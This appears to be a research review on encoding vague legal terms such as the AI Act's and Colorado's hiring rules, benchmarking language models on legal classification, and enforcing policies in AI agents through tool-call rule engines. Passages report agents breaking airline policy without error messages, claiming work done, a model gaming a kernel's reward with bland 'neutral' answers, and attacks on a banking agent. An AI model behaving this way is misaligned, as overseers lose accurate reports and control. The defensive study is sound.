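Dovier and colleagues encode vague terms without choosing a single meaning. Under Italian law, how closely an object was attached to the victim's body helps to distinguish snatch theft from robbery, but nobody can measure this closeness objectively. Their program therefore lists several levels of closeness and works out what follows from each. They use *answer set programming*, a form of logic programming in which one program can have several solutions, called answer sets. In their program, each level produces its own answer set.

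The user can then eliminate some answer sets using evidence. If a photograph shows a gap between the victim's handbag and her waist, the user adds a constraint that rules out the levels that don't fit. A conclusion that holds in every remaining answer set no longer depends on the vague term. Logicians call accepting only such conclusions *cautious* reasoning, while *brave* reasoning accepts any conclusion that holds in at least one answer set.

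For the recruiting agent, "materially influences" might have three reasonable readings. The broad reading covers any label the recruiter sees before she decides. The middle reading covers only labels that affect when or whether she reads an application. The narrow reading covers only labels that cause some applications to go unread.

```
1 { reading(broad) ; reading(middle) ; reading(narrow) } 1
consequential ← reading(broad)  ∧ label_seen
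consequential ← reading(middle) ∧ reading_changed
consequential ← reading(narrow) ∧ some_unread
```

The first line requires exactly one reading for each answer set. The results depend on how the recruiter uses the labels.

| What the recruiter does | Broad | Middle | Narrow | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens only the "useful" applications | Yes | Yes | Yes | Consequential on every reading |
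| Reads all of them, "useful" ones first | Yes | Yes | No | Readings differ |
| Reads all of them in order of arrival, with the labels visible | Yes | No | No | Readings differ |
| Sees the labels only after she has recorded her decisions | No | No | No | Not consequential on any reading |

The last row is the only one in which a cautious agent would sort without asking. In the first row, the company knows that the legal duties apply and can meet them. In the two middle rows, it can ask its lawyer, or treat the sorting as consequential and accept some extra work. Nobody has to decide what "materially" means to handle the first and last rows.

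A precedent can rule out a reading, as the photograph rules out a level. The lawyer held that ranking payroll applicants was consequential even though the recruiter read every application. The narrow reading would have given the opposite result, so the program can delete it. The two remaining readings agree on the second row, which is now settled, but still differ on the third. Horty's model would settle the third row too, because it takes into account the lawyer's reason, which was that the ranking judged merit. A program that tests a list of readings only against outcomes loses that reason.

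This technique partly answers Hildebrandt. Each reading is still precise, as a program requires, but the program keeps the competing readings instead of silently choosing one, and an auditor can see which would have changed the result. The technique doesn't help with a reading that nobody listed. For example, if a court later decides that a label is material when it affects how long the recruiter spends on an application, none of the three readings covers that.

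The judgement is therefore made in choosing the readings, as it is in choosing b in the distance formula. If somebody adds an extreme reading on which every step before a hire is consequential, no arrangement will be non-consequential on every reading, and the agent can never sort without asking. If somebody leaves out a reasonable reading, the program will report agreement where lawyers would disagree. Whether a reading is reasonable enough to include is also a vague question.

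Large rules are also harder to handle because the possible readings multiply. Five vague terms with three readings each give 243 combinations. Software can check these quickly, but a lawyer can't sensibly review them all, and the more combinations there are, the less often they all give the same result. Some combinations also make no legal sense, since a court may read one term broadly because it reads another narrowly.

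Checking whether a statement holds in every answer set can also mislead. If the evidence and precedents together rule out all the readings, the program has no answer sets, and any statement is trivially true in every one of them. A program that doesn't check for this would derive that the labels are not consequential and let the agent continue. Dovier and colleagues avoid this by requiring at least one answer set before they count a conclusion as proved. An agent should stop when there are no answer sets, because this means that somebody has recorded a contradiction.

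### Checking only the structure

*Closing the Loop*, by Armin Heydari and Torben Leowald, returns to giving a single answer but limits what the software has to guarantee. A language model translates the law and proposes an analysis in a formal language based on Catala. A small, separate program called a *kernel* then accepts or rejects the analysis. For calculations such as German court deadlines, the kernel is meant to show that the result follows from the encoded rules. For a vague term, it checks only the structure of the argument.

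The American example is again Congress's power to regulate commerce. A court may have to consider five factors, including whether the activity is economic and whether its link to interstate commerce is too remote. The language model has to mark each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and justify each mark in writing. The kernel rejects the analysis if a factor is missing, the factors are out of order, or two answers are inconsistent.

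To prove that a constraint can never fail, the kernel uses a program called an SMT solver to search for any input that would violate it, such as one that makes the tax owed less than zero. If no such input exists, the constraint holds for all inputs. This is much stronger than testing a few hundred cases, but the proof applies only to the rule as encoded. If someone has encoded the wrong rule, the kernel will confirm a wrong result. Heydari and Leowald call this the *specification gap* and propose to narrow it with worked examples from legal commentaries.

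A structural check on the "useful" and "less useful" labels might require an answer and a justification on five points:

1. whether the labels judge merit
2. whether the recruiter sees them before deciding
3. whether they change the reading order
4. whether any application goes unread
5. who can correct a label

The software could reject an analysis in which the recruiter opens only the "useful" pile yet every application is read. It could also reject one that goes from "the recruiter can correct the labels" to "the labels are immaterial" without addressing whether she ever does correct them. It could not determine whether the labels are really judgments of merit.

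The required structure can itself reflect a legal opinion. In the commerce example, the kernel enforces the rule that if an activity is not economic, the other factors cannot justify the law. A court that weighed all five factors together would reject that rule, and the kernel would then reject sound arguments. Whoever writes the recruiting agent's template makes the same kind of choice by leaving out, for example, how much time the recruiter has.

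Heydari and Leowald also want to train language models with the kernel's verdicts, which they call a perfect reward signal. That is fairly plausible for deadlines, if someone has encoded the rules correctly, but it seems too optimistic for vague terms. The kernel requires a justification for each factor but does not assess its quality, so a model could earn the reward by marking every factor "neutral" and writing a bland sentence beside it. Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that they have not yet compared the design with other legal AI systems.

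The check is more useful for preparing an analysis for human review. A lawyer who receives an analysis that has passed the check doesn't need to look for missing factors or contradictory answers, so she can concentrate on the five justifications. If she disagrees with an answer, she can change only that answer and run the check again.

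## Whether people and language models apply the definitions alike

An analysis that passes a structural check still relies on someone's answers to questions such as whether a label judges merit. If two lawyers would answer differently, the result depends on which one the company asked. Researchers have measured this kind of disagreement among programmers who encode laws, employees who classify AI systems, and language models that judge whether a rule applies. Their results are hard to compare because the studies used different tasks and different ways of deciding which answers were right.

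### Encoding the same law separately

Even a numerical speed limit leaves programmers a lot to decide. For *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Shay, Hartzog and colleagues recorded a car's speed during an hour-long commute and gave the data to 52 programmers. Each independently wrote a program that compared the car's speed with the limit and issued mock tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

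A speed limit of 55 mph does not specify when one offence ends and the next begins. If a sensor takes a reading every second and a driver stays at 60 mph for ten minutes, one program might issue a single ticket and another 600. A third might issue none, because its programmer assumed that police ignore drivers who are only 5 mph over the limit.

Some of the spread came from the instructions, since Shay and colleagues asked some programmers to enforce the letter of the law and others its intent. A third group received a specification that lawyers had reviewed. That group's results were closer together but still differed.

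The programmers had no legal training, which might explain some of their choices. Witt, Huggins, Governatori and Buckley therefore gave a similar task to legally trained coders, who separately translated parts of Australia's Copyright Act into a formal language in experiments published in 2021 and 2023. The coders' rules were much more alike when they had first agreed on the basic terms, called *atoms*, which serve the same purpose as predicates. Their rules still differed, partly because one coder would write a single broad condition where another wrote several narrow ones.

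That last difference may be harmless, because two programs can look very different and still give the same result in every case. A company comparing two encodings of a law should therefore run both on the same applications, as Shay and colleagues did with the driving data, and have a lawyer review the cases where the results differ.

Witt and colleagues also separate the technical validation of code from *legal alignment*, their term for bringing the code closer to the statute's true meaning. Agreeing on terms in advance helps much more with technical validation than with legal alignment. For example, two coders could agree on an atom called `employee`, use it identically throughout the EU's recruitment entry, and both leave out the freelancers whom the European Commission counts.

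### Classifying real AI systems

The appliedAI Initiative in Munich tried in 2023 to classify 106 AI systems that companies use. It rated 18 per cent high-risk and 42 per cent low-risk, and could not clearly classify the remaining 40 per cent. The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 per cent, depending on the unclear cases.

The AI Act was still a draft then, so these percentages can't be assumed to hold for the current law. The final wording of the filter may have settled some doubtful cases and created others. The study is still useful because it used real systems and allowed "unclear" as an answer, which most later tests do not.

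Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, turned the final Act into an online questionnaire for people without legal training. Its questions cover whether the Act applies to the system, then prohibited practices, regulated products, Annex III, the filter and profiling. Seventy-eight employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff took part. Eleven completed the questionnaire on a video call with the researchers, each for an AI system from their own work, and 67 used it alone.

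The questionnaire offered four kinds of help, and the researchers recorded which ones people opened. Participants used definitions and worked examples most. Links to the text of the Act helped least. The option to contact an expert got the highest rating in the survey afterwards, though only 9 per cent of the 67 participants opened it. An employee can value having an expert available without needing one that day.

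Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether other EU product legislation covers the system and requires an outside body to assess it. Answering it takes detailed knowledge of up to twenty other laws. The term "safety component" also caused trouble, because the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation define it differently. An engineer who knows one definition may apply it under the other law without noticing.

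These problems hardly affect a recruiting agent, which is not a safety component, but another problem might. Several participants misclassified their systems when the questionnaire asked about prohibited practices, because they thought about how somebody could misuse the system instead of what it was for. An employee could make the same mistake with Annex III by treating any spreadsheet tool as high-risk because it could rank applicants.

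The study reports no accuracy score, and all participants had access to the same help, so it shows only what they used and liked. Comparing their answers with and without the examples would have given stronger evidence. Schnitzer and colleagues mention that earlier work by Hanif and others focused on accuracy, using a decision tree for people without legal training, but it was based on a draft of the Act. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified examples, and the European Commission's draft guidelines have since supplied part of one.

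### Agreement and chance

Two people who classify the same systems will sometimes agree by luck. If both call nearly everything low-risk, they will agree most of the time even if they choose the few high-risk systems at random. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

```
κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
```

If two lawyers classify each of 100 of a company's AI systems as high-risk or not, kappa measures how closely they agree. It is 1 when they agree on every system and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict.

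| | B: high-risk | B: not high-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: high-risk | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| A: not high-risk | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two lawyers agree on 90 of the 100 systems. Each calls 10 per cent of the systems high-risk, so they would agree on 82 per cent by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If each lawyer had called half the systems high-risk and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 50 per cent and kappa 0.80.

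The low value reflects a real problem. The lawyers agreed on only five of the 15 systems that at least one of them called high-risk. A company that mainly wants to find its high-risk systems would learn little from the 90 per cent figure.

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026), four raters sorted 87 of the Act's requirements for high-risk systems by whether each mainly concerned a risk specific to AI, an organisational process or documentation. The study used the threshold of 0.61 for "substantial" agreement from Landis and Koch's widely used scale. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.69 overall. It was 0.73 for documentation and 0.61 for AI risks, which need the most judgement. For individual pairs of raters, kappa ranged from 0.46 to 0.83.

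These figures may slightly overstate the raters' agreement, because the raters had practised on 21 of the same 87 requirements and revised their instructions until they agreed well enough. All four also had a background in AI and worked at the same institution. The paper warns that agreement within such a group is evidence of consistency but does not show that the raters interpreted the Act correctly.

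Two lawyers can agree with each other and still apply a legal definition incorrectly. Suppose both exempt every system whose output a person approves, and call all others high-risk. Their kappa would be 1, but the European Commission rejects that test in its draft.

In that example, the lawyers' answers can at least be checked against the Commission's draft. Most borderline cases have no settled answer, because no court has ruled on them and the high-risk duties do not apply yet. A test of a person or a model on these cases has to use somebody's opinion as the answer key, so the score measures agreement with that opinion.

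### Language models compared with lawyers

*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) uses scores from six people with legal training, some of them still students, as its answer key. A language model, GPT-4.1 mini, first wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation for imaginary AI systems in eight areas, including hiring. Three of the six people then read each excerpt and scored how likely the system was to comply with one article of the AI Act, such as Article 14 on human oversight, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely).

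The annotators' agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa that can handle several raters and ordered scores. For one credit-scoring system, the three scores were 1, 5 and 5. Much of the disagreement came from one annotator who scored strictly and another who scored generously. Without those two, alpha would have been 0.786, but Marino and colleagues kept them in the data to avoid choosing annotators after seeing the results.

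Ten language models then scored the same excerpts, and the researchers compared each model's scores with the median human scores. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.624 for o3 mini to 0.863 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This measure penalizes each disagreement by the square of the difference, so where the median is 5, the penalty for a score of 1 is sixteen times the penalty for a score of 4.

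Small differences therefore count very little against a model. Gemini was within one point of the median on 113 of the 120 excerpts, and its average error of 0.458 points implies that it matched the median exactly on 72 to 86. It differed from the median on at least 34 excerpts, usually by one point, which may matter if a company treats a 3 as doubtful and a 4 as compliant.

Gemini's 0.863 is higher than the annotators' 0.651, but this does not show that the model agrees with lawyers better than lawyers agree with each other. The two figures are different statistics, and Gemini was compared with the median of three annotators' scores, which is steadier than any one person's score. The median also hides disagreement. For the credit-scoring excerpt, the median was 5, so a model that answered 1 was four points off even though one of the three annotators had also answered 1.

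Some models were too lenient. o3 mini scored 54.2 per cent of the excerpts above the human median and only 1.7 per cent below it. A company that used it to check its own documents would too often get a favourable result. Asking another model, GPT-4o, to be "harsh" and "critical" reduced its leniency but made its results worse on the other three measures. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

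A good score here is weak evidence that a model can recognise a high-risk system, because Marino and colleagues designed every imaginary system to be high-risk and asked only whether it met the requirements for such systems. A model could assess the recruiting agent's human oversight very well and still fail to notice, in a different setting, that the agent needed human oversight.

### Scores by risk class

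*AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues, 2026) tests classification with 339 short scenarios in four classes: prohibited, high-risk, limited risk and minimal risk. To demonstrate the benchmark, the researchers used Mistral Small 3.2, a medium-sized language model, and gave it passages that a search program had retrieved from the Act.

| Class | Scenarios | Precision | Recall | F1 |
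|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

*Precision* is the share of the model's assignments to a class that were correct. *Recall* is the share of the scenarios belonging to a class that the model found. *F1* combines the two and is low if either is low. In the high-risk row, the model missed about 10 of the 86 high-risk scenarios and wrongly labelled about 17 others as high-risk.

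It recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk scenarios and seems to have put most of the rest in the limited class. Confusing the two classes hardly matters for a constraint that only has to find high-risk systems. Missing a high-risk system is more serious, because the agent would then skip a duty that applies.

Another language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote the scenarios. Davvetas and colleagues first read the Act and drew flowcharts of its rules by hand. They then told the model to write scenarios for a particular class and treated that class as the correct answer. They checked the results informally and acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate them.

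This method makes the test easier than real classification. The prompt for prohibited systems required scenarios that "clearly violate" the Act, and its sample scenario was a system that gives citizens "social credit scores". A supplier is unlikely to describe its product that way. It might call a recruiting agent a "talent insights platform" that helps busy teams focus, and whoever classifies the agent would have to find out that it ranks applicants.

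A few borderline scenarios got into the benchmark anyway. One is a system that manipulates social media content to influence how people vote, which Davvetas and colleagues say could be either high-risk or prohibited. But each scenario has only one label, and "unclear" isn't an option, so about 40 per cent of appliedAI's real systems would have had no correct label.

Davvetas and colleagues define the limited-risk class by Article 50, which requires transparency, and Article 10, which covers data quality. Including Article 10 is a further weakness because it sets a requirement for high-risk systems, so it cannot help to separate them from limited-risk ones.

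The paper's formal summary of the Act contains another slip, which is easy to make when encoding a law. In simplified form, one of its two formulas is:

```
market_eligible(s)  ↔  high_risk(s) ∧ meets_all_obligations(s)
```

The double arrow means "if and only if". Read literally, the formula lets companies sell only high-risk systems, so it would ban systems that aren't high-risk, such as spam filters. The intended rule is presumably that a high-risk system must meet all the obligations before anyone sells it. The scenarios came from the separate flowcharts, so this mistake may not have affected them.

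### An answer key that demands a clear "no"

*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) reports a competition, run by the German company regenold, in which eight AI systems answered 110 questions about the Act. Five were assistants that companies or a university lab had built for such work, and three were general-purpose systems included for comparison. One author wrote the reference answers and listed the points that a correct answer must contain, and a second author reviewed them. A language model, GPT-5.4, then checked each system's answers against the list.

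The systems got every point right on between 62.7 and 90.3 per cent of questions. GPT-5.5 with a simple search of the Act reached 89.4 per cent, so specialist development added very little to the best result. Two assistants beat all the general systems overall, largely because they wrote shorter answers and cited the Act more precisely.

Virgolin and colleagues report failures by question difficulty, but not scores by risk class. The systems missed at least one point on 17 per cent of the easy questions, 16 per cent of the medium ones and 31 per cent of the hard ones. But hard questions had more points to miss, and once the researchers accounted for this, the link between difficulty and failure was no longer statistically significant.

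A human reviewer checked 50 of GPT-5.4's judgements and agreed with all of them, which is good evidence that GPT-5.4 applied the list properly. The check didn't test whether the list was right, because GPT-5.4 was instructed never to question the points on it.

The tested systems most often failed the question of whether an AI system is high-risk if it structures or deduplicates information for a use in Annex III. The answer key requires a clear "no", and "not necessarily" counts as wrong. Each system was tested in two modes, and GPT-5.4 marked each answer three times. Of the 48 judgements, 45 were fails. A similar question about systems that detect patterns in decisions had 43 fails.

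"Not necessarily" looks like the better answer under the Act's wording. The filter would normally exempt both systems, but not if they profile people, and neither question rules out profiling. Virgolin and colleagues accept that the annotator's preference for decisive answers may partly explain these two results.

This is stranger in the harder of the two modes, where the researchers placed an invented conversation before every question. One reply in that conversation explains that the exemption does not cover systems that profile people. A model that used this explanation had good reason to answer "not necessarily", but was marked wrong for it.

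Other failures look more like real mistakes. In one question, a contractor licenses an AI system for a region's gas supply, adapts it and uses it under its own brand. Many answers explained the contractor's duties as a provider but left out its duties as a deployer, which also apply.

The two classification benchmarks treat the word "limited" differently. It is the correct label for 84 scenarios in Davvetas and colleagues' test, but Virgolin and colleagues fail an answer that mentions "limited risk" without explaining that the Act doesn't define the term. An answer that is correct on one benchmark could therefore lose marks on the other.

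An answer key can also become wrong when the law changes. Virgolin and colleagues wrote theirs for the law as of 1 May 2026, before the Commission published its draft guidelines and before the July amendments. One question concerns high-risk systems already on the market before 2 August 2026, a date that the amendments postponed. A company that reuses the benchmark would need to correct that question first, or it might choose a model whose knowledge of the law is outdated.

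### Different readings of the same rule

Researchers can measure disagreement between models without knowing the correct answers. In a study by He and colleagues, five models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. For a rule about wanting only to benefit humanity, this happened in over 85 per cent of conversations.

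They measured the spread with *entropy*, which is zero when all the models agree and rises as the split becomes more even. In base 2, a 4–1 split has an entropy of 0.72 and a 3–2 split has an entropy of 0.97.

In tests by He and colleagues, the models also differed in how broadly they read each rule. The researchers told them to read it either narrowly, close to its words, or broadly, in line with its purpose. In conversations where this changed the answer, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average when given no instructions, but most read a rule against toxicity, racism and other harms narrowly. A company therefore can't assume that a model that reads one rule broadly will read another the same way.

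To reduce the spread, the researchers borrowed twelve methods of interpretation from law and told all the models to use the same one. They tested this on the five rules with the most disagreement. For each rule, entropy was highest or nearly the highest when the models were given no method. Many of the methods helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity.

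He and colleagues selected these five rules because the models disagreed a lot about them without a method, which left plenty of room for improvement. The gain on an ordinary rule could be smaller. The rules are also vaguer than most statutory definitions, and the five models are fairly small ones from 2024 and 2025.

The paper argues that allowing fewer methods can't increase disagreement, except when models fail to follow them. This is true if only one method remains and every model applies it the same way, but not for every smaller set. If eight of ten methods lead to "compliant" and two to "not compliant", the entropy is 0.72. If the company then keeps only one method from each side, the entropy rises to 1.

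A second approach is to rewrite the rule. One model applies the twelve methods in turn, and another revises the wording to bring the answers closer together. He and colleagues report that this also made judgements significantly more consistent. This is a sensible way for a company to find unclear phrases in its own instructions. With a statute, however, the company can rewrite only its own paraphrase, and a paraphrase that produces the same answers from every model may no longer mean what the law means.

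The choice of method has the same problem. The European Commission wants the exemption's conditions read narrowly, so a company has an official reason to tell its model to read them that way. But the company has to limit that instruction to the exemption. If it tells the model to read the whole definition narrowly, the model may also read "recruitment" narrowly and conclude that the Act doesn't cover the recruiting agent.

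Most companies would ask only one model, so they would not see any disagreement. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes how a model can apply just one of a term's several legitimate meanings without the discussion that people would normally have. In one example, an employer asks for the most "qualified" applicants. The ranking depends on how much weight the model gives to experience relative to formal training, but the employer may take the result as neutral.

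People also settle unclear terms all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues think language models are different because one system answers so many people, users tend to treat its answer as final, and there is usually no procedure for challenging it. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. They also accept that a model often has to choose a meaning to be useful.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues list uniform readings across models as a risk, whereas He and colleagues try to make models agree. Both concerns are reasonable. A recruiting agent should not treat identical applications differently because a model's reading of "material" changed. But if the term is open to interpretation, a reply that lists the competing readings and the result of each is more useful to the company than a confident yes or no. Such a reply could fail under regenold's answer key for not being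 decisive enough.

A company could also put the question to several models and treat disagreement as a warning. If five models split 3–2 on whether a label materially influences hiring, it makes sense to ask a lawyer. Even a 5–0 result could be wrong, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistake. If all five interpreted "search" in Colorado's list of exceptions broadly, they would all exempt the recruiting agent's search for candidates, perhaps wrongly.

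## Enforcing the definition inside an AI agent

A lawyer can classify the recruiting agent before it starts work, but the company still has to block each unapproved rejection when the agent tries to send it. The company can write the rule into the agent's instructions, have another model judge each step, or have a small program check every *tool call*, the command an agent issues to send an email or change a record. Researchers have tested these designs mainly on simulated customer service, using a company's policy in place of a statute.

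### Instructions and second opinions

An instruction such as "never send a rejection that a recruiter has not approved" is very easy to add. Some evidence on how well agents follow such instructions comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated customers under a written policy. Its airline tools carry out any well-formed command, even one that the policy forbids. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) gave the policy to an open model with 26 billion parameters, and 66.3 per cent of the changes it made to airline records broke the rules. The figure falls to 36.8 per cent if one clause, on when a customer has to confirm a change, is read more permissively.

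Failures like these are easy to miss. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) found that 78 per cent of GPT-4o mini's failures on the airline tasks left the database wrong without any error message. In 43 of 250 runs, the stronger GPT-5.2 also attempted changes that the researchers' checks blocked, although some blocks may have been mistaken. Newer models may do better, but if one rejects applicant 212 too early, the mail server will accept the message and the agent will probably report that the job is done.

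A company could add a separate classifier that labels each step as consequential or not. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a design that requires a decision model to reach a set probability and also uses ordinary program checks of the recorded facts. The company might hold back any message that the classifier considers at least 20 per cent likely to be a rejection. Lowering that threshold catches more rejections but also stops more harmless messages, so someone has to decide how many harmless messages to stop for each additional rejection caught.

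Asking a language model also takes time. PolicyGuard has one read the whole conversation before each change to a record. When Yu and colleagues rebuilt it, 250 simulated airline conversations needed 347 extra model calls and took 74 per cent longer on average. An applicant who has waited two weeks for an answer won't notice a few more seconds, though a customer on the phone would be annoyed. The more serious drawback for recruiting is that PolicyGuard performed worse with a different verifier model, according to its developers. Models also interpret the same rule differently, so the company would have to test the classifier again whenever it replaced the model.

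### Checking each tool call

A rule engine avoids both problems because it is an ordinary program that compares the proposed command with recorded facts. In *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, the rule starts when an agent is about to transfer money, checks whether the recipient is a family member, and asks the user to confirm if not. A rule can also stop the agent, start a predefined action or have the language model reconsider its plan.

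Wang and colleagues tried such rules on an agent that controls a robotic arm. The agent no longer carried out any of the dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. But the researchers had written the rules by hand from descriptions of the same dangers. The result is good evidence that the engine enforces its rules, but weaker evidence that the rules would cover a danger nobody had described.

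Reddy and colleagues added four checks to the airline agent, and the share of runs in which it completed its task rose from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds gave almost the same gain. Nearly all of the gain came from one check, on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked something. Another check was right only 5 per cent of the time. A company that measured only the overall improvement would keep both, so companies should examine each check's blocks separately.

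Yu and colleagues distinguish two forms of rule that look equivalent but treat missing records differently:

```
forbidden:     block send_rejection if marked_unreviewed(applicant)
precondition:  block send_rejection unless reviewed(applicant)
```

If nobody has recorded anything about applicant 212, the first line lets the rejection go out and the second holds it. This is the same problem as a blank answer about profiling under Article 6, and a precondition solves it the same way, by requiring positive proof. The proof can come only from the results of real tool calls or from what the user has said, so the agent can't satisfy the rule by writing "the recruiter has approved this".

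The measured effects vary with the task, and so do the costs.

| System and task | Effect on compliance | Effect on legitimate work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, robotic arm | Dangerous tasks completed fell to 0%, from as much as 79% in the worst category | Safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3% | 1.1 ms per check |
| Yu and colleagues, airline | Changes that broke the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% | Task success held steady or rose | Microseconds |
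| Yu and colleagues, online shop | Changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9% | Task success held steady or rose | Microseconds |
| Yu and colleagues, banking under attack | Attacks that succeeded fell from 46.5% to 0% | Ordinary tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8% | Microseconds |

In the airline test, the agent also made fewer changes (116 instead of 353) but completed at least as many tasks, so it apparently did not comply merely by doing nothing. The fall in ordinary banking tasks is within the margin of error for the 16 tasks tested, but the rules may have caused it. They allow payments only to people the user has named or paid before, so they also block payment of a genuine bill if the account number appears only in the bill.

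Speed is no obstacle in other systems either. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a median of 0.19 milliseconds per decision at the server with 32 agents working at once, and a change of less than 7 per cent in average running time. *AgentWall* (2026) reports a similar delay in a very small test. The one mistake it lists was unrelated to speed, as the system denied a command to delete a folder when it should have asked the user.

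An earlier design puts the check before the agent's choice. In 2021 Emery Neufeld, Guido Governatori and colleagues attached a supervisor to an agent that had learned to play Pac-Man by trial and error. Using defeasible deontic logic, the supervisor removed the moves that the rules forbade, and the agent chose the best of the rest. If every move broke a rule, the supervisor looked for the least bad one. This works well in a game with only a few possible moves at a time. A recruiting agent can write any email, so it is more practical to check each one after the agent proposes it.

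### Errors in the rules

Somebody still has to turn the policy into rules, and companies will be tempted to let a language model do it. Yu and colleagues' system does this, then checks the rules with an ordinary program. The program repaired or rejected 37 per cent of the airline rules and 13 per cent of the shop rules because they could not have worked. For example, the shop's policy requires the agent to identify the customer first. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was identified, including the two that look customers up. A recruiting agent would get stuck in the same way if it had to verify an applicant's details before taking any action, including opening the applicant's file.

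Other errors produce a rule that runs but has the wrong meaning. A telephone company's policy required staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The model's version prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, the only time staff should send them. Yu and colleagues found the error by running the rule on old conversations, where it refused 47 of 49 requests in successful runs.

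*AgentSpec* gives a similar example, in which a model turned a vague warning about pouring liquids into a ban on all pouring, including watering a houseplant. GPT-4 also mistranslated legal statements in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Three of its four translations ran without errors but encoded the wrong norm, and two of those placed an obligation on the wrong people. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a rule that always gives the same answer can still give the wrong one, for instance because an exception is missing.

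A company can test its rules on past recruitment before switching them on. In *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a rule-based checker gave the same verdict on all 2,975 tool calls whether it judged them one by one or afterwards from the record. If a rule would have blocked 580 of last year's 600 rejections, all properly reviewed, it needs correcting. Old records are less useful for finding rejections that the rule wrongly lets through, because someone first has to work out which rejections lacked a proper review.

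### What AI developers require

The company's contract with its language model supplier adds another definition. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each restrict automated decisions in sensitive areas, and two of them changed their wording in November 2026. The table uses OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| Developer | Areas | What the rule covers | What a human must do |
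|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 20 November 2026 | Twelve, given as examples | Any step that "materially" affects someone's important interests, such as their safety, their rights or their use of essential services | Review |
| Anthropic, from 12 November 2026 | Eleven, each with a list of acts | Recommendations in any of these areas | Review meaningfully, with the training or experience to judge the output and the authority to change it |
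| Google, last changed in December 2024 | Seven, given as examples | Automated decisions with a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" | Supervise |

All three explicitly include employment. Anthropic's wording is by far the easiest to encode, because it lists screening, ranking, advancing and rejecting candidates, which a programmer can match to the agent's functions. It has no influence test like Colorado's, so a ranking counts even if the recruiter gives it little weight. In California, human review can exempt a decision from the rules entirely, whereas Anthropic's customers must provide human review and still tell the applicant that AI was involved.

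Anthropic's policy excludes carrying out a decision that a person has already made, which resembles Colorado's exception for communicating decisions. It also excludes applying fixed rules when the model makes no judgement about the individual, such as labelling applications that lack a forklift licence. Internal summaries and analysis are excluded too, unless they are the "ultimate" recommendation. "Ultimate" is hard to apply if the recruiter reads only the agent's two-line summary of each application.

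Favourable decisions can skip review in four situations, including paying an insurance claim and granting a public benefit. Hiring is not one of them, which makes sense when only one applicant can be hired, because inviting one applicant usually makes it more likely that another will be rejected.

The new text also settles whether the high-risk requirements cover internal tools. In 2025, Anthropic's *Usage policy update* limited them to outputs that consumers see and excluded dealings between businesses, so a ranking shown only to a recruiter arguably fell outside them. The replacement, which Search Engine Journal's *Claude's New Rules Target Fake Sources Built To Sway AI Answers* reports appeared on 8 October, applies to anyone who uses Anthropic's products to make such a recommendation.

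OpenAI's current wording suits agents better than its old wording. A saved copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) prohibits automating "high-stakes decisions" without human review. The current version refers to "actions", which include transactions, submissions and other steps. Sending a rejection is plainly a step, even if it is debatable when the decision was made. But the new text depends on the word "materially", which OpenAI doesn't define.

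Another clause in OpenAI's policy is harder to reconcile with recruiting because it prohibits evaluating people based on their personal traits, including by profiling, with no general exception for human review. Ranking applicants is profiling under the EU's definition. OpenAI presumably means something narrower, since a ban on all profiling would leave the policy's employment entry with little to regulate. OpenAI's terms of use go further and prohibit using output about a person for any employment decision. Whether a recruiter's approval is enough therefore depends on which agreement covers the company's account.

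Google's rule is more ambiguous. A rejected job applicant has suffered a detriment, but she normally had no right to the job, so a literal reader might say the decision affected no "individual right". The rule's mention of employment suggests Google means the phrase more broadly.

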